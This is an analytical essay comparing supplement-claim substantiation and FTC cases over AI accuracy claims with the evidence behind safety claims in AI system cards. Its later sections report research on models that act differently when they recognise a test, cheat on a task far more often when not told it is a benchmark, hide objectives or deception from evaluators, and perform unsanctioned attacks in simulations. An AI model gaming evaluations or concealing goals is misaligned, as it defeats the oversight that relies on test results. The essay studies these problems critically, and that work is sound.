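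Across all the participants, Prevagen did not do significantly better than the rice-flour placebo on any of the nine tests. Quincy then emphasized the results for people who had the fewest problems at the start, based on an eight-question screening test for early dementia. It reported on the 100 people who scored 0 to 2, and on the 61 of them who scored 0 or 1. The table shows the p-values for the difference between Prevagen and placebo. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if Prevagen had no effect, and Quincy counted 0.05 or less as significant.

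| Test | Score 0–1 (61 people) | Score 0–2 (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a word list | 0.125 | 0.324 |
| Recalling it after a delay | 0.704 | 0.465 |
| Learning a maze | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Recalling the maze after a delay | 0.011 | 0.107 |
| Simple reaction time | 0.015 | 0.250 |
| Choice reaction time | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Recognizing repeated cards | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Matching the previous card | 0.220 | 0.944 |
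| Matching the card before that | 0.747 | 0.934 |

Six of the 18 comparisons were significant, but only the repeated-cards test was significant in both groups. Neither word-list test was, although word recall was the first benefit in Quincy's advertising. In the smaller group, people who took Prevagen recalled 11% more words after 90 days than at the start, a significant improvement. Those who took the placebo improved by 2%, and the difference between the two was not significant.

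According to the FTC's *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2025), Quincy's researchers ran dozens of such analyses after the main result failed. Each has a one in twenty chance of looking significant even if the capsule does nothing. In 36 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who testified against Quincy, compared the method to picking the winner of a horse race after the race. She also said that Quincy should have corrected statistically for the number of analyses, even if it had planned them in advance.

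Quincy answered that Prevagen is for healthy people without dementia, so the least impaired participants were the ones who mattered. That would have been a good reason to focus the trial on them before seeing the data. In Quincy's favor, six significant results out of 18 is more than chance would usually produce. But the results were far from independent, because the same people took all nine tests and one group was part of the other. Quincy could have settled the matter by running a second trial on only the least impaired people. An AI developer that ran dozens of benchmarks and advertised only the few its model won would face much the same objection.

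The FTC and New York sued in January 2017, and a district judge dismissed the case that September. According to CSPI, a consumer group that supported the appeal, the judge held that the agencies had shown only an increased risk that the claims were wrong, not that they were wrong. If that reasoning had been upheld, it would have badly weakened the substantiation doctrine. The appeals court revived the case in 2019.

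In March 2024 a jury considered eight statements about Prevagen, a memory supplement, under New York law. It found that competent and reliable scientific evidence supported none of them and that all eight had a tendency to deceive. But it found only two materially misleading: that Prevagen reduces memory problems associated with aging, and the same statement with the words "clinically shown" added. It is hard to see why "Prevagen improves memory" was not also found materially misleading, since buyers presumably care whether the supplement does that.

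The judge nevertheless barred all eight statements nationwide. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2024), he explained that they made similar unsupported claims and that Quincy had kept using them after the trial. He refused New York's request for penalties, partly because of evidence that the defendants "intended no harm." A Supreme Court decision had already ended the FTC's claim for money in 2021, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by Truth in Advertising, an advocacy group that had complained to the FTC about the company in 2015. The judgment therefore barred Quincy's main advertising claims without fining the company. By mid-December 2024 Quincy had removed its memory-improvement claims, according to the group's update to *Jury Hands Down Verdict in Prevagen Deceptive Marketing Case* (2024).

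Quincy appealed, and three judges heard arguments on February 26, 2026. *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026), the law firm Mintz's account of the hearing, reports that Quincy called the ban on the other six statements "punishment without liability" because the jury had not found them materially misleading. The FTC relied on the "fencing-in" doctrine, which lets a court forbid conduct related to a proven violation. The judges asked whether the jury had really acquitted Quincy on those six statements, given that it had found no adequate evidence for any of them. New York asked for another chance to seek penalties. The court had not ruled when Mintz published its account in March.

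The FDA's line between disease claims and structure/function claims did little to prevent this. In 2012 the agency warned Quincy about marketing that mentioned Alzheimer's disease. But it allows structure/function claims about mild memory loss associated with aging, and the two statements the jury most clearly rejected were about memory problems associated with aging. Their wording was probably acceptable under the FDA's rule, even though the evidence for them was inadequate. A court order against the claims came almost eight years after the lawsuit was filed.

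Buyers can also sue, and companies sometimes pay large sums as a result. In June 2026 a California court gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements over the joint health claims of a supplement called Joint Juice (Stern, 2026, *After 12 years, Joint Juice litigation ends with $90M in settlements*). That litigation took even longer than the government's case against Quincy, but the risk of such a large payment probably worries a company more than an FDA courtesy letter does.

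### Choosing the easier claim

Fish oil sellers have an unusually clear choice between two kinds of claims. The FDA allows them to make qualified health claims about omega-3 fats and heart disease or blood pressure, but only if they state the limits of the evidence. They can also print "promotes heart health" with the standard disclaimer, without saying how strong the evidence is.

Assadourian, Peterson and colleagues found in *Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US* (JAMA Cardiology, 2023) that 2,082 of 2,819 fish oil products made at least one health-related claim. Of those 2,082 products, only 399 used a qualified health claim, while the other 1,683 (81%) made only structure/function claims.

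The count covers a single point in time, so it can't show that sellers had moved from one kind of claim to the other. Some sellers may also have avoided the qualified claims because the wording is long and hard to fit on a bottle. Even so, it is not surprising that most sellers choose a short, positive claim over a longer one that includes doubts when the law allows both. We should expect the same under any rule that sets up classes of claims for AI developers. If "supports safe deployment" needed less evidence than a specific claim about weapons, developers would have a reason to prefer the vaguer claim.

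### Do people take in the disclaimer?

The disclaimer is meant to correct a misunderstanding that seems to be real. The inspector general cited academic research finding that consumers may assume the FDA has reviewed or approved a product if the label has no disclaimer. That finding doesn't show that the standard text corrects the assumption.

Several experiments suggest that the disclaimer on dietary supplements generally has little effect on what people believe about the products. *Policy Makers' Paradigms and Evidence from Consumer Interpretations of Dietary Supplement Labels* (France and Bone, 2005) examined how people interpret the claims and the disclaimer. *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* (Dodge and Kaufman, 2007) tested whether the disclaimer changed people's judgments of a product. *The Impact of Warnings, Disclaimers, and Product Experience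 on Consumers' Perceptions of Dietary Supplements* (Mason, Scammon and Fang, 2007) compared disclaimers with warnings.

Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed the research in a 2015 Health Affairs paper whose title states their conclusion: *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. The research is limited and fairly old, but experiments of this kind probably overstate how well the disclaimer works, because participants asked to look at a label are likely to read more of it than shoppers comparing prices in a pharmacy.

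The disclaimer may serve a legal purpose even if few people read it, because it marks the product as something other than a drug. But that would be a poor reason to copy it for products where a disclaimer is meant to inform the reader.

### The dispute over placement

Recent lawsuits have been about where the disclaimer goes on the bottle. Nearly the whole industry has put an asterisk after the claim on the front and printed the full disclaimer once, on the side or back, instead of repeating it on every panel with a claim, according to the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026). The council complained of a "recent uptick" in class actions over this practice in *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025), its response to the FDA's letter of December 11, 2025.

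In that letter, the FDA said it wanted to drop the every-panel requirement to reduce label clutter and unnecessary costs. The lawsuits continued. On February 27, 2026, a federal judge in Washington State refused to pause a class action against Amazon, *Medal v. Amazon.com Services*, noting that the FDA had not definitely announced a change, that a change would probably not apply to past sales, and that nobody knew when the agency would act. The council therefore petitioned the FDA in May for a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. It also asked the FDA to declare that the agency's position applied retroactively and overrode private lawsuits.

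The council makes two main arguments about the text. Congress required only that the statement "contains" the disclaimer, and the council argues that an asterisk makes the disclaimer part of the statement wherever the full disclaimer is printed. That argument is reasonable. The council also argues that a disclaimer can "appear" on the front panel through an asterisk that directs the buyer to it. That argument is weak, and the council concedes in a footnote that the FDA spoke in 1997 of keeping the claim and the disclaimer in the "same field of vision."

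The courts' view of asterisks gives the council more support. A federal appeals court held in *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024) that an asterisk alone signals to consumers that a claim has qualifications. Several district courts have said much the same, some in supplement cases. But these decisions concern whether a label would deceive a reasonable buyer, and a label clear enough to avoid that can still break a rule about placement.

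The council also points out that in 25 years of inspections, import checks and warning letters, the FDA never objected to the practice. It argues that the agency could not simply have been overlooking violations, because it enforced other technical labeling rules. But the FDA said in its letter only that it had hardly ever enforced the requirement, not that the industry had been complying. Companies had good reason to think the FDA would not act against them, but that does not mean they had followed the regulation.

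As a matter of policy, the industry is probably right that a label need not repeat the disclaimer. If reading it once changes few people's minds, printing it three times will mostly use up space. The council would still require pamphlets and catalogs to print the disclaimer on the same page as the claim, because readers may not go back to look for it. A long system card has the same problem, since a single disclaimer at the front would do little for someone who reads one table near the end.

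### Proposals to change the law

The dispute over disclaimer placement does not address the evidence behind the claims. In 2012 the inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for explicit power to make companies hand over their substantiation. The FDA said it would consider this, and explained that it can ask companies for their evidence but they do not always agree to provide it. It accepted the other recommendations, to improve its filing of notices and to watch the market more closely for missing disclaimers and disease claims.

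In 2022, Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Braun proposed a more modest change, the Dietary Supplement Listing Act, which would have required companies to register their products and labels with the FDA. Congress did not pass it. A list would let the FDA see what is on sale and let the next inspector general draw a random sample, but it would not show whether any claim was true.

In July 2026 the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, called for supplements to be reviewed before they are sold. The critics' case is fairly strong, because people had already bought the products in both of the known problem cases. The inspector general found weak evidence in companies' files, and the Prevagen litigation showed how long a company can keep advertising while the government tries to prove that its evidence is inadequate.

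The industry replies that nobody can patent vitamin C, so a company that paid for the trials needed for approval would also be paying for its competitors. Many cheap and familiar products might disappear from the shelves, or their makers might stop explaining what they are for. Reviewing claims would also cost the government money. If the 29,000 products estimated in 2012 had carried about three claims each, as those in the inspector general's sample did, the FDA would have had nearly 90,000 claims to examine. That is a rough upper figure, since some products make no such claim. Still, the inspector general warned that reviewing every claim could be prohibitive without dedicated funding.

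Letting the FDA demand the evidence for particular claims would avoid most of that cost. The agency could start with products that make suspicious claims, and a company with good studies would need to do little more than send them. This power would not have stopped Quincy from advertising its subgroup results on the first day, but the FDA could have asked for the full trial results years before a jury saw them.

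## Enforcement against false accuracy claims for AI products

AI companies already need evidence when they advertise a figure or function that somebody can check. In 2024 and 2025 the FTC applied its ordinary substantiation doctrine to the sellers of an AI-text detector, a legal chatbot, a weapons scanner and facial recognition software. The Texas attorney general also settled with a company over the error rate it advertised to hospitals.

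### A detector with "98% accuracy"

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Marketers, students and other writers could use it free within limits. For about a year from September 2023, they could also pay $49 a month for unlimited use and suggested rewrites. Workado claimed on its website that the detector was 98% accurate, and in places 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

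According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, Workado did not train the detector. It used a free, downloadable model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text, and whose name included the word "academic". The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. They did not use blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or any text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

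The students tested the model on texts they had kept out of its training and published the results. Workado took its 98.3% from the results for academic writing, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday prose. On non-academic text the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written passages, which the FTC called barely better than a coin toss. Workado had not itself tested the model on the kind of text its customers submitted.

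The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model classifies correctly, while the 53% figure is the share of AI-written texts it catches. If both come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model would have missed nearly half of the AI-written texts but wrongly flagged only about one human text in 25. That is little use to a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but an honest student was less likely to be wrongly flagged than the coin-toss comparison suggests. The FTC should have been more careful in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content.

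Workado's mistake resembles the FDA's example of a children's memory product whose maker had studied only elderly people. Workado could have avoided this mistake with one modest test. A random sample of 1,000 marketing texts of known authorship would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point around a result of 98%, easily enough to show whether the true figure was closer to 98% or 75%.

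### What Workado must hold and keep

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, bars the company from making any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence both when it first makes the claim and whenever it repeats it. The evidence must be scientific where experts in the field would expect that, and it must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered with all other relevant evidence. Timeliness matters for this product because a test against the chatbots of 2023 may reveal little about a detector's performance on newer ones.

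For any test it relies on, Workado must keep the data, a description of where the data came from, and the proportion of texts in each class. It must also keep the test protocols, its reasons for choosing a particular metric, and its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones such as confusion matrices (tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer). Because a model can score well on examples it has already seen, Workado must also keep documents on any steps it took to prevent overlap between training and test data.

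The most useful item on the list may be the company's explanation of why its test data suits the way people will use the product. Workado could not have convincingly explained why research abstracts were a good test for marketing copy.

For five years after it last publishes a claim, Workado must also keep any test, study or complaint it has that casts doubt on the claim. The supplement companies that answered the inspector general apparently sent mostly favorable studies. If Workado did that, FTC staff could ask for the rest, and the company would have 10 days to produce it. The order lasts 20 years. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but it did not have to pay anything.

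The FTC seems to have considered making Workado publish its evidence. The agency's Federal Register notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence for each claim within a day of making the claim. That duty would have gone further than the supplement rule, but it appears in neither the April draft of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final order. Both versions still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence," so someone probably deleted the provision and overlooked the cross-reference.

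Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to have its detector independently tested. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the company to disclose the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already adequately addressed the alleged conduct. Workado's customers, like people who buy fish oil supplements, may therefore never see the evidence behind the product's claims.

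### A hallucination rate for hospitals

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software for summarizing patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000," where a hallucination is a statement with no basis in the patient's record. According to Paxton, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. His investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

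Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces agreed to correctly disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure that hospital staff know how far to rely on them. Advice about reliance is more useful than the supplement disclaimer, because a nurse can act on knowing which parts of a summary to check against the chart, but would gain little from reading that no agency had evaluated the software.

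The company denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which by its account did not mention safety or impose a financial penalty. The agreement ends after five years, and the attorney general can rescind it after one. Paxton did not have to prove his findings in court, so the settlement does not establish that the rate was wrong.

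Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, and that the company had spent several years developing one. This reasonably defends its effort, but makes the advertised number harder to trust, because a hospital could not know what "severe" meant without studying the company's definition.

### How much testing would the claim need?

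Suppose that the true rate of severe errors is p, and that reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 cases without an error.

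| Summaries checked, with no severe errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Finding no severe errors in 100,000 summaries would not prove the company's claim, because reviewers would get that result about 14% of the time even if the true error rate were twice the advertised one. Supporting the claim would take 300,000 cases with no severe errors, or about 474,000 with one.

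Pieces produced enough summaries for such a test. It had announced more than 5.4 million of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But someone would have to compare each summary with the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 comparisons would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician.

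The formula also assumes the summaries are a random sample of those the software will write in use, and that the errors are independent. Hospital data easily violates both assumptions. A patient who stays for two weeks may get a new summary every day, and if an early mistake carries over into the later ones, those 14 summaries provide little more evidence than one. Results from routine admissions may not hold in intensive care. A new version of the model could also make different errors, so the company would need a reason to think the old results still applied.

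Reviewers must also recognize every severe error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n and the company needs 600,000 apparently clean cases. This is a serious problem with hallucinations because many are plausible, and a hurried reviewer may accept an invented detail that fits the rest of the record.

The definition of an error can matter even more. If a summary lists a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, one reviewer might call the error severe because the patient could miss the best treatment, while another might call it moderate because a doctor would probably check. A company could lower its advertised rate without improving its software by no longer counting such errors as severe. The unit also matters, and the figure Paxton quoted does not include one. If it meant one severe error per 100,000 statements and each summary contained 20 statements, one summary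 in 5,000 would have a severe error.

The claim could still be true if the company checked fewer than 300,000 cases, but the company would need other good evidence for it. It could also make a smaller claim, such as "Reviewers found no severe errors in 10,000 summaries." That is easy to support if reviewers checked that many, though the company would still have to explain what it counted as severe.

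### A robot lawyer, a weapons scanner and unbiased software

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and charged members $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company never tested whether the service's legal features worked like a human lawyer and had no attorneys check their quality or accuracy. A glowing quotation on its website, credited to the Los Angeles Times, came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers. The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

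Evolv Technologies sold schools scanners that it claimed would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When school officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv agreed to the order that accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a court entered it in December 2024. Evolv now needs competent and reliable evidence for its performance claims, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

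IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company had no tests to support either claim, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested the company's algorithms and found that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms did not rank in the top 100 on one common measure. IntelliVision had also trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. The settlement forbids claims about the technology without "competent and reliable" testing, Quartz reported. The FTC finalized the settlement in January 2025.

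Evolv told customers that the outside tester of its scanner was "fully independent." The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment and remove unfavorable findings from the report. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report but withheld a 52-page version, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives. Quincy had similarly emphasized the favorable parts of its memory trial, but it disclosed that it had run the trial itself.

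IntelliVision's claim was harder to interpret because people disagree about what makes software biased. In a second statement, Ferguson (2024) declined to choose a definition, noting that "bias" might refer to unequal error rates, the developers' intentions or their care in training the system. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One of these was that error rates were equal across sex and race, which was not true of the software.

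This reasoning could apply well beyond facial recognition. Under Ferguson's approach, a developer that calls its model "safe" or "aligned" without explanation would need evidence for each meaning a reasonable customer might take from the word. NIST had already measured error rates for facial recognition, but the FTC would have to establish what customers understood "aligned" to mean and then find a way to test for it.

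### Why regulators could bring these cases

Most of the companies had made express claims, so the agencies did not have to argue much about what an advertisement implied. The claims also concerned measurable outcomes. The FTC did not need its own measurement against DoNotPay, because the company had promised a lawyer's performance and never tested for it. In the Workado and IntelliVision cases, outsiders had already published measurements. Without the students' results, the FTC could still have objected that Workado had no suitable test, but it would have struggled to show how far the claimed 98% was from the actual accuracy.

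The cases also involved paying customers, who had contracts they could cancel or subscriptions they might regret buying. This made it easier to see why the claims mattered and gave the FTC people to notify. By contrast, a statement that an AI model cannot help make a weapon reassures many people who will never buy the product, and a refund would not help them if the statement were false.

The remedies were still modest. Commissioners disagreed over whether the FTC could let schools cancel their Evolv contracts, because the part of the law it had used allows injunctions but not compensation for past harm. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but not the cancellation right. According to Ferguson, she thought the right amounted to undoing the contracts and compensating the customers. He thought the agency was "on the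 very edge of its authority" but still acting lawfully, because the right stopped only future payments and returned no money to the schools.

Neither commissioner objected to requiring evidence for Evolv's claims. Ferguson also wrote that the Supreme Court was right to reject the FTC's earlier, broader view of its power to recover money, so his support did not come from a general wish to expand the agency. Sayyed, who criticized the FTC's July 2026 proposal, also accepts enforcement against express claims like these. People who disagree about how far the FTC should regulate AI can agree that a company advertising 98% accuracy should have a test to support it.

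The FTC kept bringing such cases after its leadership changed. It opened the DoNotPay, Evolv and IntelliVision cases under Lina Khan and finalized the DoNotPay and IntelliVision orders in early 2025. It brought the Workado case after Ferguson became chairman. In 2026 it turned to statements that are harder to deal with, with the July proposal on implied promises and an investigation of frontier developers' safety statements.

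All five companies settled, so no court has decided how much testing an AI accuracy claim requires. A large AI developer could afford to litigate over a benchmark for years, as Quincy did over one memory trial, and the two sides would probably call experts who disagreed about which tests their profession accepts.

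## Safety claims in system cards and the evidence behind them

Workado could have checked its advertised accuracy on a thousand texts of known authorship. A developer can't draw a similar sample to check its claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden goal, because it is claiming that something is absent.

Researchers who work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) distinguish absolute, comparative and threshold claims. An absolute claim concerns the risk from the system itself, as in "this model is very unlikely to cause serious harm." A comparative claim compares the system with something else, usually the developer's previous model. A threshold claim places the system above or below a limit the developer has set. Comparative claims are the easiest to test, because the developer can give both models the same prompts, but a model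 can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

### Three claims from three developers

The refusal claim in the table below comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), which refers readers to the system card for details. The threshold claim comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and the alignment claim comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). All three companies have since released newer models.

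| Model | Claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests" | Astra gave fewer unsafe answers to the requests OpenAI tried | Astra is a safer model than Sol |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | "did not reach any of the Critical Capability Levels in any area" | The model stayed below Google's thresholds in Google's tests | The model cannot give serious help with an attack |
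| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | "shows no new concerning alignment properties" | Anthropic looked for new problems and found none | The model has no new problems |

The two readings of each claim answer the first of the FDA's four questions about evidence, which is what the claim means.

The evidence fits OpenAI's claim on the narrow reading, because the company drew its test requests from actual use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused fewer harmless requests, which matters because a model could look safe by refusing everything.

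The broad reading is hard to defend on the FDA's last question, about the research as a whole. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity evaluations to see whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the tested version lacked a protection that the model as sold had. Nobody had asked Astra to attack outsiders, so the result doesn't contradict a claim about how it answers harmful requests. But the result is much harder to reconcile with the claim on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was the world's best aligned model.

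Google's claim depends on its definition of a Critical Capability Level, which its safety framework describes as a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set these levels, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. A model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers did not find the prompts and tools that would bring it out. Google's sentence is therefore acceptable as a report of test results, but it is too strong as a statement about what the model could do when other people use it, and Google did not state any uncertainty.

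Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was below its CB-2 threshold took considerable judgment. The company had teams attempt difficult scientific tasks with the model's help, in one scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's claim. But 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

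These are opinions about what people could have done unaided. Results from a second group working without the model would be better evidence, for the same reason that the FDA prefers trials with a placebo. The teams also had significant operational trouble, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than the model's limits. A clumsy setup makes a claim of inability look better supported, so a company has less incentive to fix it than when testing an accuracy claim, where it makes the product look worse. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but described such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes," and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that crossed the line.

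The Opus 5 claim passes if it means that Anthropic searched and found nothing new. The broader reading, that Opus 5 has no new problems, holds only if the search would have found them. "New" here means new relative to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. By September, Anthropic rated that risk as low rather than very low for Fable 5.1. A series of cards that each reported nothing new could therefore mislead a reader who had lost track of the starting point.

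### Turning a system card into tests

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried to check developers' safety claims from the outside. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they identified 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the rest concerned internal workings, or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat.

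The researchers then selected 97 suitable prompts from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of harmful requests. These covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims. The prompts under a benchmark's bias heading, for example, don't necessarily test the claims under a system card's bias heading. The trial in the FDA's weight-loss example had the same fault.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then rewrote the prompts in seven ways, for example by changing the group a request was about, and tested both models on the resulting 1,836 variants. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases as ones where a model had refused the original but complied with the variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these (6%). In the others, the rewriting had removed the harmful intent or the model had not truly complied.

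Those 19 failures contradicted six of the nine claims that a failure to refuse could contradict. They came from about 3,700 attempts, a rate of roughly one in 190. At that rate, the claim that a model "refuses harmful requests" is quite accurate unless it means that the model always refuses. The true number of failures may be higher, since people checked only the cases the classifiers flagged, and the classifiers could have missed some.

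Whether a test result contradicts a safety claim can depend on how the claim is read, as one of the researchers' examples shows. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic described the model's results on a bias benchmark and wrote that declining to answer "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs." Moshood and colleagues got the model to list ethnic slurs in five out of five attempts and counted this against the claim. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was explaining one benchmark result. The variant prompt was also closer to a request for information, since it asked which slurs people would use, while the original asked for slurs to use against someone. But a reader who saw the sentence by itself might well take it as a general promise. Under the FTC's approach, Anthropic would be responsible for that meaning too if the interpretation was reasonable.

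The study's first count is its most useful finding. If nearly half of the safety claims in two leading developers' cards can't be tested with ordinary access to the model, a duty to hold evidence would leave outsiders relying on the developer's word for those claims, much as they rely on a supplement maker's signed assurance.

### Can tests of behavior show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that even the developer's own tests are inadequate for some claims. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks and concluded that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers mostly supply records of what the model did in their tests. But a model that hides an objective during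 testing leaves the same record as one that never had a hidden objective.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test results. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that tests of behavior are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model shows demographic bias or has a particular ability. A single success proves that a model has an ability, though no number of failures can rule it out.

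To check for hidden objectives and deception, they also want developers to examine a model's internal activity. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In one experiment they cite, probes detected between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that the field is not yet mature enough to settle whether a model is deceptive or has hidden objectives, and outside testers generally lack the access needed to use these methods.

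The best reply is that the argument proves less than its title claims. It assumes a model that hides perfectly. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden goal would pass any one test with probability q, and that a model without one always passes. After k independent tests without a failure, the odds that the model has a hidden goal are

new odds = old odds × qᵏ

In Seth and Sankarapu's case, q is 1 and clean tests don't change the odds. If q is 0.5, ten clean tests cut the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Developers argue along these lines. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* bases its case on misalignment on eight numbered claims. The first is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," which amounts to saying that q is well below 1.

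This reply is weakest in assuming that the tests are independent. A model that sees through one test will probably see through others like it, so ten similar tests may count for little more than one. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Still, the law of substantiation requires evidence that experts in the field would accept, not proof. Similarly, no trial can show that a drug never causes a rare side effect. A developer can probably substantiate "we think a hidden goal is unlikely, for these reasons," but not "the model has no hidden goals."

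### Models that recognize a test

How well q can be estimated depends partly on whether models know when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined what Anthropic reported about this in the Mythos 5.2 card. An automated investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from the company's behavioral audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had privately treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

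Anthropic claimed "no new concerning alignment properties" for Opus 5. In about a third of the audit transcripts, the model apparently acted partly on the belief that it was in a test. This figure doesn't show whether it behaved better as a result. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so a reader can't work out how far to discount the audit. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the percentages, which no rule required.

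An informal experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% versus 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice describes the work as tentative. If the result holds up, a developer could run an honest test, report the result accurately and still understate how often its customers will see the behavior by a factor of about five.

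Supplement research has no equivalent, because a capsule does not respond to being studied. Participants in a trial may change their habits because they know researchers are watching, but a placebo group would change in the same way, so the two groups can still be compared.

### The system tested and the system in use

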